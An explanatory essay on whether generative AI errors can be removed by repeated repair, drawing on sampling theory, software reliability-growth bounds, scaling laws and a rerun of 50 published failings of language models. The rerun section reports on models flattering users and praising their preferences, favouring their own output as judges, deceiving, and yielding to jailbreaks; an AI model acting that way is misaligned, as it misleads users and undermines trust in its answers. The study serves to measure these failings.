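# Can the errors of generative models be removed by more data and engineering?

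## The claim, the repair cycle and how reliability is measured

A generative model is a computer program trained on many examples to produce new text, images, video or actions. The best-known ones are used in ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google). Each of these products is built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that continues a piece of text. All three products make mistakes. In *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, the programmer Lefkowitz (2026) quotes the warnings about this that their makers still displayed in September. ChatGPT's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Lefkowitz wonders how a user is supposed to know which information is important.

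Besides printing warnings, developers collect a model's failures, change its training data or design, retrain it, release a new version and start over. The claim at issue is that repeating this cycle for long enough will make the model behave reliably.

### Why the same prompt can succeed and then fail

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt (the user's request), the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

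p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. When T, the "temperature", is near zero, the software almost always draws the top-scoring token, and raising T makes unlikely tokens more probable. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, compares the procedure to the autoregressive models of economics, which forecast a series from its own past values, and attributes the fluency of the output to the random draw.

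Developers could have the software always choose the top-scoring token, but it would still make errors because that token can be wrong. Text made that way also tends to be flat and repetitive, and a user who wants ten ideas or a second draft needs the output to vary. Image and video generators mostly get their randomness from the noise they start with and remove in steps, so new noise leads to a new picture.

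Small chances of sampling a wrong token add up over an answer. Suppose a reply has 20 points at which a wrong token would spoil it, and the model samples a right one 99.9% of the time at each. The whole reply is then right 98% of the time, so one run in fifty fails even when nothing changes between runs.

Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, found this variation while testing Google's Gemini 3. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (Mind Matters, 2026), he describes asking for a picture of a possum with five body parts labelled. OpenAI's GPT-5 had earlier got four labels wrong on the same prompt, but Gemini got all five right. A day later Gemini produced a better drawing, again with correct labels, but with six instead of five. Smith suspected that Google's staff had seen his published example and trained the model on it. He tried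 asking for six labels, then a kangaroo, then a rabbit, then six labels again, and all of these attempts failed. One possum had a part labelled "vibarisaie", presumably a misspelling of "vibrissae", or whiskers. These failures were consistent with his suspicion, but when he tried the original prompt again, it also failed twice.

Smith then revised, or at least added to, his explanation, saying that chance variation makes such tests hard to interpret. Eight runs are indeed too few to distinguish a repair that works only for the original prompt from luck. If the six-label drawing counts as a success, the original prompt succeeded in two of four runs and the variations in none of four. If all eight runs had been equally likely to succeed, both successes would still have fallen on the original prompt about one time in five (6 of the 28 possible placings).

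A random error appears on only some attempts at a prompt, while a systematic error appears on nearly every attempt. In *Are better models better?* (January 2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans gave an example that looks systematic. He asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. He tried asking without guidance, pointing to the source, supplying the PDF, explaining where in it to look, and telling the system to browse the web. He got more than one wrong figure and never the right one.

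Random and systematic errors need different fixes. If failures are random and independent, running a prompt three times and taking the majority answer cuts a 2% failure rate to about 0.12%. Majority voting doesn't correct a systematic error, and it may even make the wrong answer look more reliable. Correcting a systematic error requires a change to the model, its data or its tools.

### The repair cycle

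Mislabelled animal drawings are a reasonable example of a failure class, a kind of error that people can describe and test for. Developers begin a repair cycle by finding failures. They read complaints, search usage records, hire testers to provoke errors, and run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They then write a test for the class, which might consist of a thousand requests for labelled animals, several runs of each, and a rule for marking the results. They have to keep some animals out of the training data, because a model trained on possums may label possums correctly and still fail on kangaroos.

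The developer then makes the changes, retrains the model and runs the test again. A careful developer also reruns the tests for other classes, in case the change has broken something. The developer releases the new version to users and uses their complaints in the next round of repairs. The error rate that remains in the class after the repairs so far is its residual error.

The levers are these:

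- Data curation means choosing, cleaning and adding training examples. For the drawings, developers might add correctly labelled anatomical plates of many species and throw out bad ones.
- Architecture is the design of the network, including how it represents its input. More pictures may not help much if the design handles lettering badly.
- Post-training is training after the first large pass over text or images, using worked examples, human ratings or automatic checks. Developers can aim it at a single failure class, which also makes it a likely source of narrow fixes.
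- Test-time reasoning is extra computation that a model spends on intermediate steps before it answers, such as listing the body parts and their positions before drawing anything.
- Tools include search engines, calculators and ordinary programs. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches relevant documents and places them in the prompt, so that the model can work from them and not from its training alone.

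A tool can improve the product without changing the model inside it. The dispute is partly about whether that counts as repairing the model.

According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), companies have spent years on retrieval, and it has begun to raise accuracy, but not to 100%. The remaining errors are also harder to find, because people easily catch an obvious fabrication but miss errors in a plausible citation or a mostly correct summary. Omissions may be even harder to notice. In a Yale School of Medicine study that Axios describes, AI-generated drafts of clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long symptoms had lasted. Readers have little to report when a detail is missing, and unreported errors never enter the repair cycle.

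### Counting successes

Three measures describe how often a model gets something right. Pass@1 is the chance of success on one attempt. Pass@k is the chance of success on at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the chance of success on all k.

If a model succeeds on 98% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, its pass@1 is 98%. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.02⁴, or almost 100%. Its pass^4, the chance that all four succeed, is 0.98⁴, or 92%, and its pass^100 is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%.

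The right measure depends on who checks the output. A programmer with a good automatic test can generate four versions of a function and keep one that passes, so pass@k is the right measure. A company that puts a chatbot on its customer-service line can't filter answers this way. In the Mind Matters article on the possum, Smith worries that a bot may answer identical queries in various ways, some correct and some not, which pass^k detects.

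The 13% figure assumes that attempts are independent and that every prompt is equally hard. Consider a different model that always answers 98 prompts out of 100 correctly and always gets the other two wrong. Its average is also 98%, but its pass^100 and pass@100, averaged over the prompts, are both 98% too, because repeating a prompt never changes the result. If p is the success rate on a given prompt, pass^k is the average of p^k over all prompts, and pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k. Telling the two models apart therefore takes repeated runs of a benchmark. From such runs, Rabanser and colleagues (2026), as summarised by arachnemag, in *AI's Reliability Gap*, report that reliability trails accuracy by a large margin.

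Engineers count reliability in nines. Each additional nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, as from 99% to 99.9% success. To complete a hundred attempts in a row 99% of the time, the model with random errors would need to succeed on about 99.99% of single attempts. Its failure rate would have to fall from one in 50 to one in 10,000, an improvement of a little over two nines, on a task where a casual user already finds it nearly perfect.

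### What "converges to reliable behaviour" could mean

The strictest version of the claim is that errors will fall to zero. Few people who know these systems promise that. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observed in 2024 that perfect accuracy is inherently hard for systems that learn from statistics. They added that it often isn't the goal, because fraud detection and weather forecasting are useful as soon as they beat the previous method. The problem, they argued, is that people expect a consumer product to work the same way every time, as software does.

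A more modest reading is that errors fall to a floor low enough for the intended use. A floor is an error rate above zero that further work of the same kind does not reduce. Coding agents, systems that let a language model write and run code over many steps, are an example of errors becoming rare enough for practical use. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the field closely, recounts that these agents went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily work with the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Willison describes the models themselves as incremental improvements, so a small gain was enough to make a practical difference to users. This shows that the rate of coding errors became tolerable for many programmers, but not whether it has reached a floor.

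The floor might also be too high. Whether it is depends on the task as much as on the model, and above all on how much work it takes to check the output. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026), Evans describes a marketing team that needs pictures, has ChatGPT make 500 and keeps the 50 good ones. Rejecting 90% does no harm there, since anyone can spot an error such as a cat with six legs. The same error rate could make a model useless for his census question, because he could check the figure only by looking it up himself, which was the work he had hoped to avoid.

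Finally, errors may move to other classes. The overall error rate is the sum, over all failure classes, of w × e, where e is the error rate in a class and w is the share of use that falls in it. A repair lowers e for one class, but the overall rate may not fall, because the repair may raise e in another class, or because people who find the model better may give it harder work, which changes the shares. These changes are hard to track because of the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together make up much of a model's use. Hardly any of these situations has its own test.

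### Who holds which position

The companies that build the models expect each release to remove some of the failures of the one before. That expectation holds only if the number of failures is finite, repairs work without adding new faults, the way people use the models stays stable, and somebody notices the failures. It doesn't require zero errors, and the companies didn't promise that in the warnings on their products in September 2026. They can point to evidence for this expectation such as Willison's account of the coding agents.

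Evans took a more guarded view in 2025. He wrote that error rates were, as far as anyone knew, a fundamental property of the technology, not a gap that "a bit more engineering" would close, as Apple closed one by adding copy and paste to the iPhone. In the same essay he allowed that the models might converge on being right 99.99% of the time, in which case it might not matter whether they understand anything, and he said that no theory could settle the question. In 2026 his emphasis shifted but his view hardly changed. In the February interview with Stratechery he was more interested in products and competition, and in tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. In a June episode of The a16z Show, *AI Eats the World?* (2026), he explains, according to its description, why many of the most important questions about AI remain unresolved.

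Smith is much firmer. In Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models*, from January 2026, he denies that the failures are incidental glitches. He argues that the models find statistical patterns in words without knowing how the words relate to the world, so they cannot tell true statements from false ones, and that more data and computing power will not change this. He grants that training by experts improves answers to the prompts it covers, and in the possum article he calls it the more promising path, but he objects that experts cannot anticipate every prompt. This long-tail argument depends on how far training on some prompts carries over to others. His argument about words and the world implies that errors will occur but not how often, so it fits a model that fails one time in ten about as well as one that fails one time in ten thousand.

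Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and the technology chief of the AI company Scaled Cognition, has a more specific reason for doubt. He told Axios that developers train models for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, and that training for anything other than truth makes models less truthful. He calls the results "plausibility engines". If he is right, the error floor comes from what models are trained for. Developers could presumably lower it where they can check truth automatically, but would struggle elsewhere.

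The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has changed his position the most, though he would not say that he has changed it. In 2025 he was arguing that the industry had bet on the wrong design. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that failing to eliminate hallucinations (invented statements that a model presents as fact) would limit the technology's commercial potential. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) reports that his remedy was neurosymbolic AI, which rebuilds human logic explicitly rather than relying only on training with vast datasets. A June 2025 article on the website of City St George's, a university in London, likewise argues that gradual improvement cannot cure the models' tendency to misinform, and proposes the same remedy.

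In April 2026, Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* applied that description to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Leaked source code had shown a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, conventional if-then programming of the kind he had recommended for decades. He concluded that Claude Code had improved because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. By November, Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, conceded "an argument that things are improving", though perhaps too slowly to justify the money, and still called the systems poor at following instructions. So he now accepts large gains in the whole system but credits them to the rules around the model.

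Willison's dates suggest that this gives too much credit to the conventional code around the model. Claude Code had included such code since its release in February 2025, but the jump to everyday reliability came nine months later, when new models arrived. Anthropic may well have improved the surrounding code in the meantime. To separate the two effects, someone would have to test the old model with the new code and the new model with the old code.

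## The argument that removing errors one by one works, and what it assumes

Software engineering has a formal counterpart to the expectation that each release will remove some of the previous release's failures. Engineers who assess programs for nuclear plants and other critical systems want to know how reliable a program will become if its makers keep fixing faults as they appear. In the 1990s Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, of the London firm Adelard, derived a limit on the failure rate that holds however common or rare the individual faults are. This limit is the strongest formal version of the argument that removing errors one by one works, provided that its assumptions hold.

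### A bound on the failure rate

In ordinary software, a fault is a mistake in the code that makes the program fail on certain inputs. Suppose that a fault spoils a fraction r of all uses, and that programmers remove it the first time it causes a failure. The chance that it has caused none in T uses is (1 − r)^T, which is close to exp(−rT). It can spoil the next use only if it is still there, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after T uses is

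r · exp(−rT)

Very common faults contribute little, because programmers have almost certainly found them by then. Very rare ones also contribute little, because they hardly ever show. The most damaging fault is somewhere in between: the expression is largest when r = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this on average, so a program that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most

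N/(eT)

*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) compared this bound with a wide range of industrial and experimental data, and the bound appeared to hold.

If a program has 1,000 faults and people have used it a million times, its expected failure rate is at most 1,000/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or about 0.04%, which is one failure in 2,700 uses. After ten million uses, the upper bound is 0.004%. The bound falls by a factor of ten each time total use grows tenfold, so the first such reduction takes nine million further uses and the next takes 90 million.

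Developers don't need to observe any failures to apply the bound. If they can estimate N on the day of release, they can state a limit for any later date. The limit applies only to the average, so a particular program can exceed it. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) gives the example of a single fault with a rate of 4/T. The fault has about a 2% chance of surviving T uses, and if it does, users face a failure rate about eleven times the one-fault bound.

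Brady, Anderson and Ball independently reached much the same result using methods from thermodynamics. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, they argue that the failure rate of a large program after t tests is at most k/t for some constant k, and stays close to that limit over a wide range. They also prove that debugging removes the smallest number of faults consistent with the tests the program has passed. A program with an excellent record may therefore still contain most of its original faults, and a change in how people use it can expose them.

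### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

The best-known evidence of how rarely a software fault can cause a failure comes from Edward Adams, a researcher at IBM. In 1984 he estimated how often each known fault in nine large IBM products would do so. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints his results. The first two columns below give the figures for one product, with Adams's months converted to years. The third, calculated from them, gives each group's share of failures before any repairs.

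| Average running time before the fault shows | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

The other eight products look much the same. About a third of the faults in each were so rare that a single installation would meet a given one about once in 5,000 years. Hatton (2001) writes in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* that around 2% of faults caused most of the failures.

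This makes early repairs very productive and later ones much less so. Even if programmers had removed the faults in the table from most to least frequent, they would have had to remove about 12% of them to cut the failure rate tenfold and about 60% to cut it a hundredfold. The second tenfold cut would thus have needed about four times as many repairs as the first, and each of those faults would have taken much longer to appear.

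Littlewood describes the same slowdown in a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. Testers had run the program nearly twelve times as long, and its failure rate had fallen by a factor of less than four. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound is an upper limit and the actual rate can start well below it and approach it slowly.

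Knowing more about the faults can lower the worst-case bound on the failure rate. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield assume that the logarithms of the fault rates follow a bell curve, which fits Adams's data better than the power law Adams used. For complex software, their bound is two or three times lower than N/(eT), but it still falls only in proportion to 1/T.

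### The four assumptions

The argument assumes that there are finitely many faults, that repairs work and add no new faults, that the pattern of use is stable, and that people or programs notice the failures. These assumptions are only approximately true even for ordinary software. They are more doubtful for a trained network, which has no list of separate faults because the same billions of numerical weights produce both its right and wrong answers.

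This makes it unclear what N would count. When Gemini mislabelled Smith's possum, kangaroo and rabbit, it may have shown one fault (it labels anatomy badly), three faults (one per animal), or a separate fault for each combination of animal and number of labels. The count depends on how many other prompts a repair also fixes. If one round of training on labelled drawings fixes the whole class, N is small and the bound guarantees quick progress. If each round fixes only the prompts it included, N is close to the number of possible prompts and the bound guarantees almost no progress. Bishop and Bloomfield note that their prediction is invalid once people have found more than N faults, and nobody has a good way to estimate N for a network in advance.

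A programmer can remove a fault by deleting a line of code, but retraining usually only makes an error rarer. This alone does little to weaken the argument. If each repair only halves a fault's rate, its expected rate x falls by at least x²/2 per use. After T uses, x is therefore below 2/T, and the total for N faults is below 2N/T. This bound is about five times weaker than the original, but it still improves by one nine for each tenfold increase in use.

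The new faults that corrections introduce are a more serious problem. Hatton cites evidence that one in seven corrections to ordinary software was itself faulty. If each faulty correction adds one new fault, and the same proportion holds when programmers correct those, programmers who start with 1,000 faults must correct about 1,170 in total. They still remove them all eventually, but they never would if each correction added one new fault on average. Littlewood raises the possibility that a real system will settle at the level where new faults arise as fast as programmers remove old ones, and says that the available records can't rule this out.

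There is some reason to expect networks to forget, because training on one task adjusts weights that other tasks depend on. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) models a learner that can forget. Each time a situation comes up, the learner masters it with probability w if it hasn't yet, and forgets it with probability u if it has. If these probabilities are the same for all situations, the share of situations it handles correctly levels off at w/(w + u), however long training lasts. With w at 99% and u at 1%, that share is 99%. Only a change in the training method that lowers u relative to w could reduce the remaining 1%.

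A program's reliability can depend on stable use even when nobody changes the code. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) works through a tiny program with a common starting section and two branches of equal length. During testing, 99% of runs take one branch and 1% take the other. Customers then use the branches equally. The less-tested branch now runs fifty times as often as it did in testing, and the bound on the whole program's failure rate rises by a factor of 17. If the testers had split their runs evenly, the bound would not have risen. Bishop suspects that something similar happened to a commercial teleswitch, whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of accumulated use, possibly when it moved from field trials to full operation.

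People's use of language models changes constantly, because they give a better model harder work. The bound still applies after a change if use then stays stable for long enough, but the developer loses some of the benefit of the earlier testing.

Finally, somebody has to notice the failures, and readers can easily miss some, such as the omissions in the Yale clinical notes. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for this with d, the average number of failures a fault causes before programmers correct it. The bound becomes Nd/(eT). If users report one failure in fifty, d is 50, and the bound for 1,000 faults and a million uses rises from 0.04% to 1.8%.

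Underreporting at a constant rate therefore slows progress by a constant factor, and more use can make up for it. The same is true of partial repairs and of a single change in the pattern of use. A permanent floor on the error rate requires something worse, such as errors that nobody recognises or repairs that do as much harm as good. An unlimited stock of faults doesn't in itself create a floor, but it can make progress extremely slow.

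### How common are the errors nobody has seen?

Developers can estimate how common undiscovered kinds of error are in total, even though they can't list them. Suppose a team sorts 1,000 error reports by kind, and 60 of them are the only report of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is that about 60/1,000, or 6%, of further errors will be of a new kind.

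To see why, we can take one report at random and look for another of the same kind among the other 999. In 60 cases out of 1,000, there won't be one. The next report is in nearly the same position, so it has about the same chance of being of a new kind.

The estimate can help a team decide whether its current list is worth working through. If the model's error rate is 2%, and developers could fix every kind of error on the list without side effects, only the unseen 6% of errors would remain. The error rate would fall to 2% × 6%, or 0.12%, an improvement of a little over one nine.

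But the estimate would be the same whether the 6% consisted of ten kinds of error or ten thousand. The team could soon find and remove ten kinds, but ten thousand could take years. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts the reports. If it files every mislabelled animal separately, more reports become one of a kind, and the estimate rises although the model is the same. The method also covers only errors that someone reports. A theorem about the facts that models invent applies the same count of items seen once to training data.

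### Why error falls slowly as data grow

Developers also improve models by adding data in bulk, without aiming at particular failures. Experiments at Baidu, OpenAI and elsewhere found that error then tends to follow a power law:

error = A · n^(−β)

Here n is the amount of data, A is a constant, and the exponent β sets how quickly error falls as n grows. When β = 1, a tenfold cut in error takes ten times the data, as in the Bishop–Bloomfield bound. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that the exponents in the large experiments were below 0.5. With an exponent of 0.3, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten times the data, and a tenfold cut takes 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150 times the data.

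Hutter, then at DeepMind, looked for the simplest learner that could produce such a curve. His learner only memorises. Each example contains one feature, such as a word, with a correct label. The learner answers correctly if it has met that feature before and fails if it hasn't. If feature i has frequency θ(i), the expected error after n examples is

Σ θ(i) · (1 − θ(i))^n

Each term has the same form as a fault's contribution to a program's failure rate, with the frequency of a feature in place of the rate of a fault. If m features are equally common, the sum after n examples is about exp(−n/m), so the error falls exponentially, by a factor of ten for every further 2.3 × m examples.

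Real data are rarely so even. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the item at rank i has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a few items are very common and a long tail of items are rare. Hutter shows that the error then falls as a power law with exponent β = α/(1 + α), which is always below 1. For example, β = 0.3 corresponds to α ≈ 0.43. After n examples, the learner has seen almost every item with a frequency well above 1/n. Each rarer item is negligible on its own, but together they make up a sizeable share of future examples.

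Bishop and Bloomfield's bound for software assumes a finite number of faults, N. If the list of features is infinite instead, N/(eT) is infinite too, and the error can fall more slowly than 1/T. The number of situations a chatbot can meet may well be finite in principle, but if it is large enough, developers will never collect enough data for that finite limit to help.

Hutter's curves also leave out any error that comes from noise in the data, such as contradictory labels, which more examples of the same quality can't remove. A measured error curve can follow a power law closely and still level off above zero as more data is added.

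An obvious objection to Hutter's model is that its learner can't generalise, while neural networks can. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares his model with one in which layers of rules generate the data, somewhat as a grammar generates sentences. A network learning these rules follows an S-shaped curve, improving little at first and then quickly once it has enough examples to infer them, as experiments with deep image networks confirmed. The amount of data it needs to reach that point grows exponentially with the number of layers of rules. Errors in a task with a compact rule, such as counting letters, might therefore disappear fairly suddenly. For errors about unrelated facts, such as those about obscure people, there is no rule to learn, so Hutter's memorising learner is a better guide.

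Novikov argues that studies of debugging and of deep learning have independently found the same power laws. He thinks the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and less on how the learner works. Because different mechanisms can produce identical curves, he concludes that nobody can infer a system's inner structure from its curve. Slow improvement is therefore poor evidence that a network merely memorises. He says his model leaves out generalisation and the transfer of skills.

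Models that connect images with text are less accurate on concepts that are rare in their training data. Udandarao and colleagues found this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) by comparing how often each concept appeared in the data with the models' accuracy on it. The models did much worse on concepts that never appeared than on common ones. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency, so each further gain of the same size took many times more examples. If, for example, ten times as many examples of an animal add ten percentage points, going from 50% to 90% takes 10,000 times as many. Few rare animals have that many photographs. Common concepts may also be easier for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't prove that extra pictures of a rare animal would bring the full gain.

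### Choosing the data

A repair cycle should do better than these curves, because developers aim new examples at known failures instead of adding them at random. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) studied a related idea, ranking training examples by usefulness and keeping only the most useful. It showed that in theory a good enough ranking could make error fall faster than a power law, perhaps even exponentially. Error also fell faster than a power law in experiments with image classifiers trained on reduced versions of three standard datasets, CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet.

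A good ranking is hard to find. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten methods on ImageNet and developed one that takes little compute, needs no labels, and performed about as well as the best methods that rely on labels. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reports weaker results for methods that score every example and use the scores to decide which to keep. When these methods kept 30% of the data or less, the range in which selection would save the most, performance dropped considerably and they could no longer beat the power law.

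Novikov asks which situations developers should train on, and how often, if users will meet them in different proportions. Hutter's memoriser gives a rough upper limit on how far choosing the examples could reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose developers could supply exactly one example of each feature, starting with the most common. If error fell as a power of the number of examples with an exponent of 0.3 on random data, the exponent would be 0.43 on the chosen data. Cutting error tenfold would then take about 215 times as many examples, compared with 2,150 times as many for random data. The curve is still a power law, because an example of one feature teaches this learner nothing about the others. To escape the long tail, developers need training that carries over to situations it didn't include.

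### Does every nine take the same amount of work?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team for five years, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. If "work" means the repairs that engineers make, his claim is compatible with a bound under which each nine takes ten times as much use.

Brady and colleagues expect the failure rate of a large program after T uses to be k/T, where k is a constant. If so, the number of faults that appear between T and 10T uses is the area under that curve, k · ln 10, or about 2.3k, whatever T is. With k = 100, the failure rate is 1% after 10,000 uses, 0.1% after 100,000 and 0.01% after a million. Engineers make about 230 repairs to reduce the rate from 1% to 0.1%, and about 230 more to reduce it to 0.01%.

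Other curves lead to different results. The first row below is for equally common faults, and the last is for the long tail with an exponent of 0.3, where each repair fixes one rare situation.

| How the failure rate falls with use | Use needed for one more nine | Repairs needed for one more nine |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | The same number of further uses each time | A tenth as many as for the last nine |
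| As 1/T | 10 times the total so far | As many as for the last nine |
| As T^(−0.3) | About 2,150 times the total so far | About 215 times as many as for the last nine |

Karpathy's claim fits the middle row. IBM's programmers would have needed about four times as many repairs for their second nine as for their first, which puts their case between the middle and last rows.

His claim and the bound can both be true only if use and the capacity to find failures in it grow tenfold with every nine. Engineers have the same number of failures to find each time, 230, but among ten times as many successes. In a car with a human driver, software can flag the moments when the driver takes over, so finding failures takes little effort. If a person has to check every answer for a plausible falsehood, the checking also grows tenfold, and each nine no longer takes the same amount of work.

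If a product grows from a million users to a billion and each person uses it as much as before, total use grows a thousandfold. That is enough for three nines on the middle row, but not quite enough for one on the last row. Beyond a few billion users there are no more people to add, so further growth has to come from heavier use or from programs that generate test prompts. Generated prompts lower the failure rate that users experience only to the extent that they resemble what users ask, which is the same difficulty as with Bishop's neglected branch.

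## Fifty published failings, tested again on newer models

Many failings that researchers documented in language models between 2022 and 2025 have since faded, as the argument for convergence predicts. The broadest evidence comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings*, in which Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford University repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 22 of the 50 effects had largely disappeared.

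### How the rerun worked

The 50 claims date from late 2022 to late 2025. They cover reasoning errors, flattery and deception, cultural bias, the handling of long texts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The 20 models came out between July 2024 and September 2026. They come from eight developers and include both large and small models. Anyone can download some of the models, while others run only on a company's servers.

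For each claim, Queen and Zou ran the original setup on the newer models and compared the effect with the published one. A relative effect size of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it is gone. They fitted a trend line to the results by release date and took its value on September 30, 2026. If a fifth or less of the original effect remained, they classed the claim as expired.

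| Verdict | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of a long text, inventing references |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failing to reverse a learned fact, losing track of instructions over several turns, inventing names of software packages, giving in to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgment |
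| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring its own output when acting as a judge, praising whatever the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

Most of the expired claims concern tasks with a definite right answer, so developers can write thousands of practice questions and mark the answers automatically. Preferences and judgment are harder to mark. Roughly this division would follow if Klein is right that the error floor comes from what developers train models for. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) had also argued in July that claims about what a system cannot do are especially likely to go out of date.

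The division has exceptions, though. Newer models also largely stopped leaking private details from meeting summaries, and stopped leaving more questions unanswered in Arabic than in English, though neither task is like getting a sum right. Five of the nine claims about reasoning no longer held for newer models, and neither did six of the eleven about flattery and deception, but these counts are too small to add much.

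### How long the failings lasted

The expired claims lasted about 16 months on average, according to *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a report for the Russian magazine TechInsider. The shortest-lived failing was a habit of reasoning for too long about simple arithmetic, which faded a month and a half after publication. A stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted the longest, at more than three years.

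That average excludes failings that haven't expired, which are more than half of the total, and the newest claims had less than a year to expire. Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the failings were still visible two years after publication, so the median failing lasts more than two years. Queen and Zou summarize their results by saying that most claims had faded or shrunk substantially within 15 months, which sounds faster because it includes claims that only weakened.

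The fastest case took six weeks, which is hardly enough time for a developer to read a paper, build training data, retrain a model and release it. Either developers already knew about the problem or a more general improvement removed it. The date is where a fitted line crosses a threshold, though, so it could easily be off by months. If general improvements do remove failings that nobody targeted, that is more encouraging for convergence than targeted repairs are, because such improvements could also help with the long tail.

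### Invented references

Queen and Zou describe one claim in more detail, from a 2023 test in which Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and checked whether the cited works existed. They found that 55% of the references were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, these models rarely invented references, though some other models still do. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post named after the study, Turner (2026) reads the results as showing that the best models' rate is at or near zero, and adds that any rate above 0.00% is too high.

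The rule for expiry is much more lenient than that. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the claim would count as expired even if models still invented one reference in nine. A fivefold cut in errors adds only 0.7 of a nine of reliability. The best models have cut invented references by much more than this, but an "expired" verdict on another claim means only that errors fell at least fivefold.

The study can also count a claim as expired when the bias has reversed. One expired claim was that models prefer abstracts written by AI to those written by people. Its trend line passed zero and continued into a preference for abstracts written by people. If the line is right, developers have replaced one bias with another, possibly a smaller one.

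Invented references in published science have meanwhile become more common. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. This is consistent with the rerun, because the number of invented references in print depends on how many researchers use a model, which model they use and whether they check its references, and researchers in 2025 didn't have GPT-6.1-Sol. The error rate of the best models can therefore fall while the total number of errors grows.

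Some users get the benefit of a new model almost at once. In data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, most AI traffic ran on models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*). Vercel's customers are largely software developers, who can switch models by editing a line of code. A scientist used to a particular chatbot may take longer to switch. A new model may also be a small, cheap one that still has the old failing.

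### Would less famous failings have faded too?

The 50 claims are widely cited, so they are not a random sample of what goes wrong, and developers read the literature. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, said in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". Developers have almost certainly observed a failing that becomes a running joke, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

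So 44% is probably too high an estimate for failings in general. It is better evidence of what happens to a failing once it has attracted attention, so it supports the assumption that repairs work but not the assumption that somebody notices every failure. Selection may also have lowered the figure somewhat, since a failing that persists keeps collecting citations. Even a random sample of 50 would have left a wide range of uncertainty, from about 30% to 58%.

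The list also ends in 2025. Queen and Zou retested old failings on newer models, so their percentages can't include any failings that the newer models introduced. A developer who removed 22 faults and added 30 would get the same score as one who removed 22 and added none.

A second problem is that researchers publish their prompts, often with the right answers, and later models may have trained on them, as Smith suspected Gemini had on his possum prompt. If this happened often, the study would show that developers had fixed the answers to particular prompts rather than whole classes of failure. Testing the models on new questions of the same kind would settle this for each claim.

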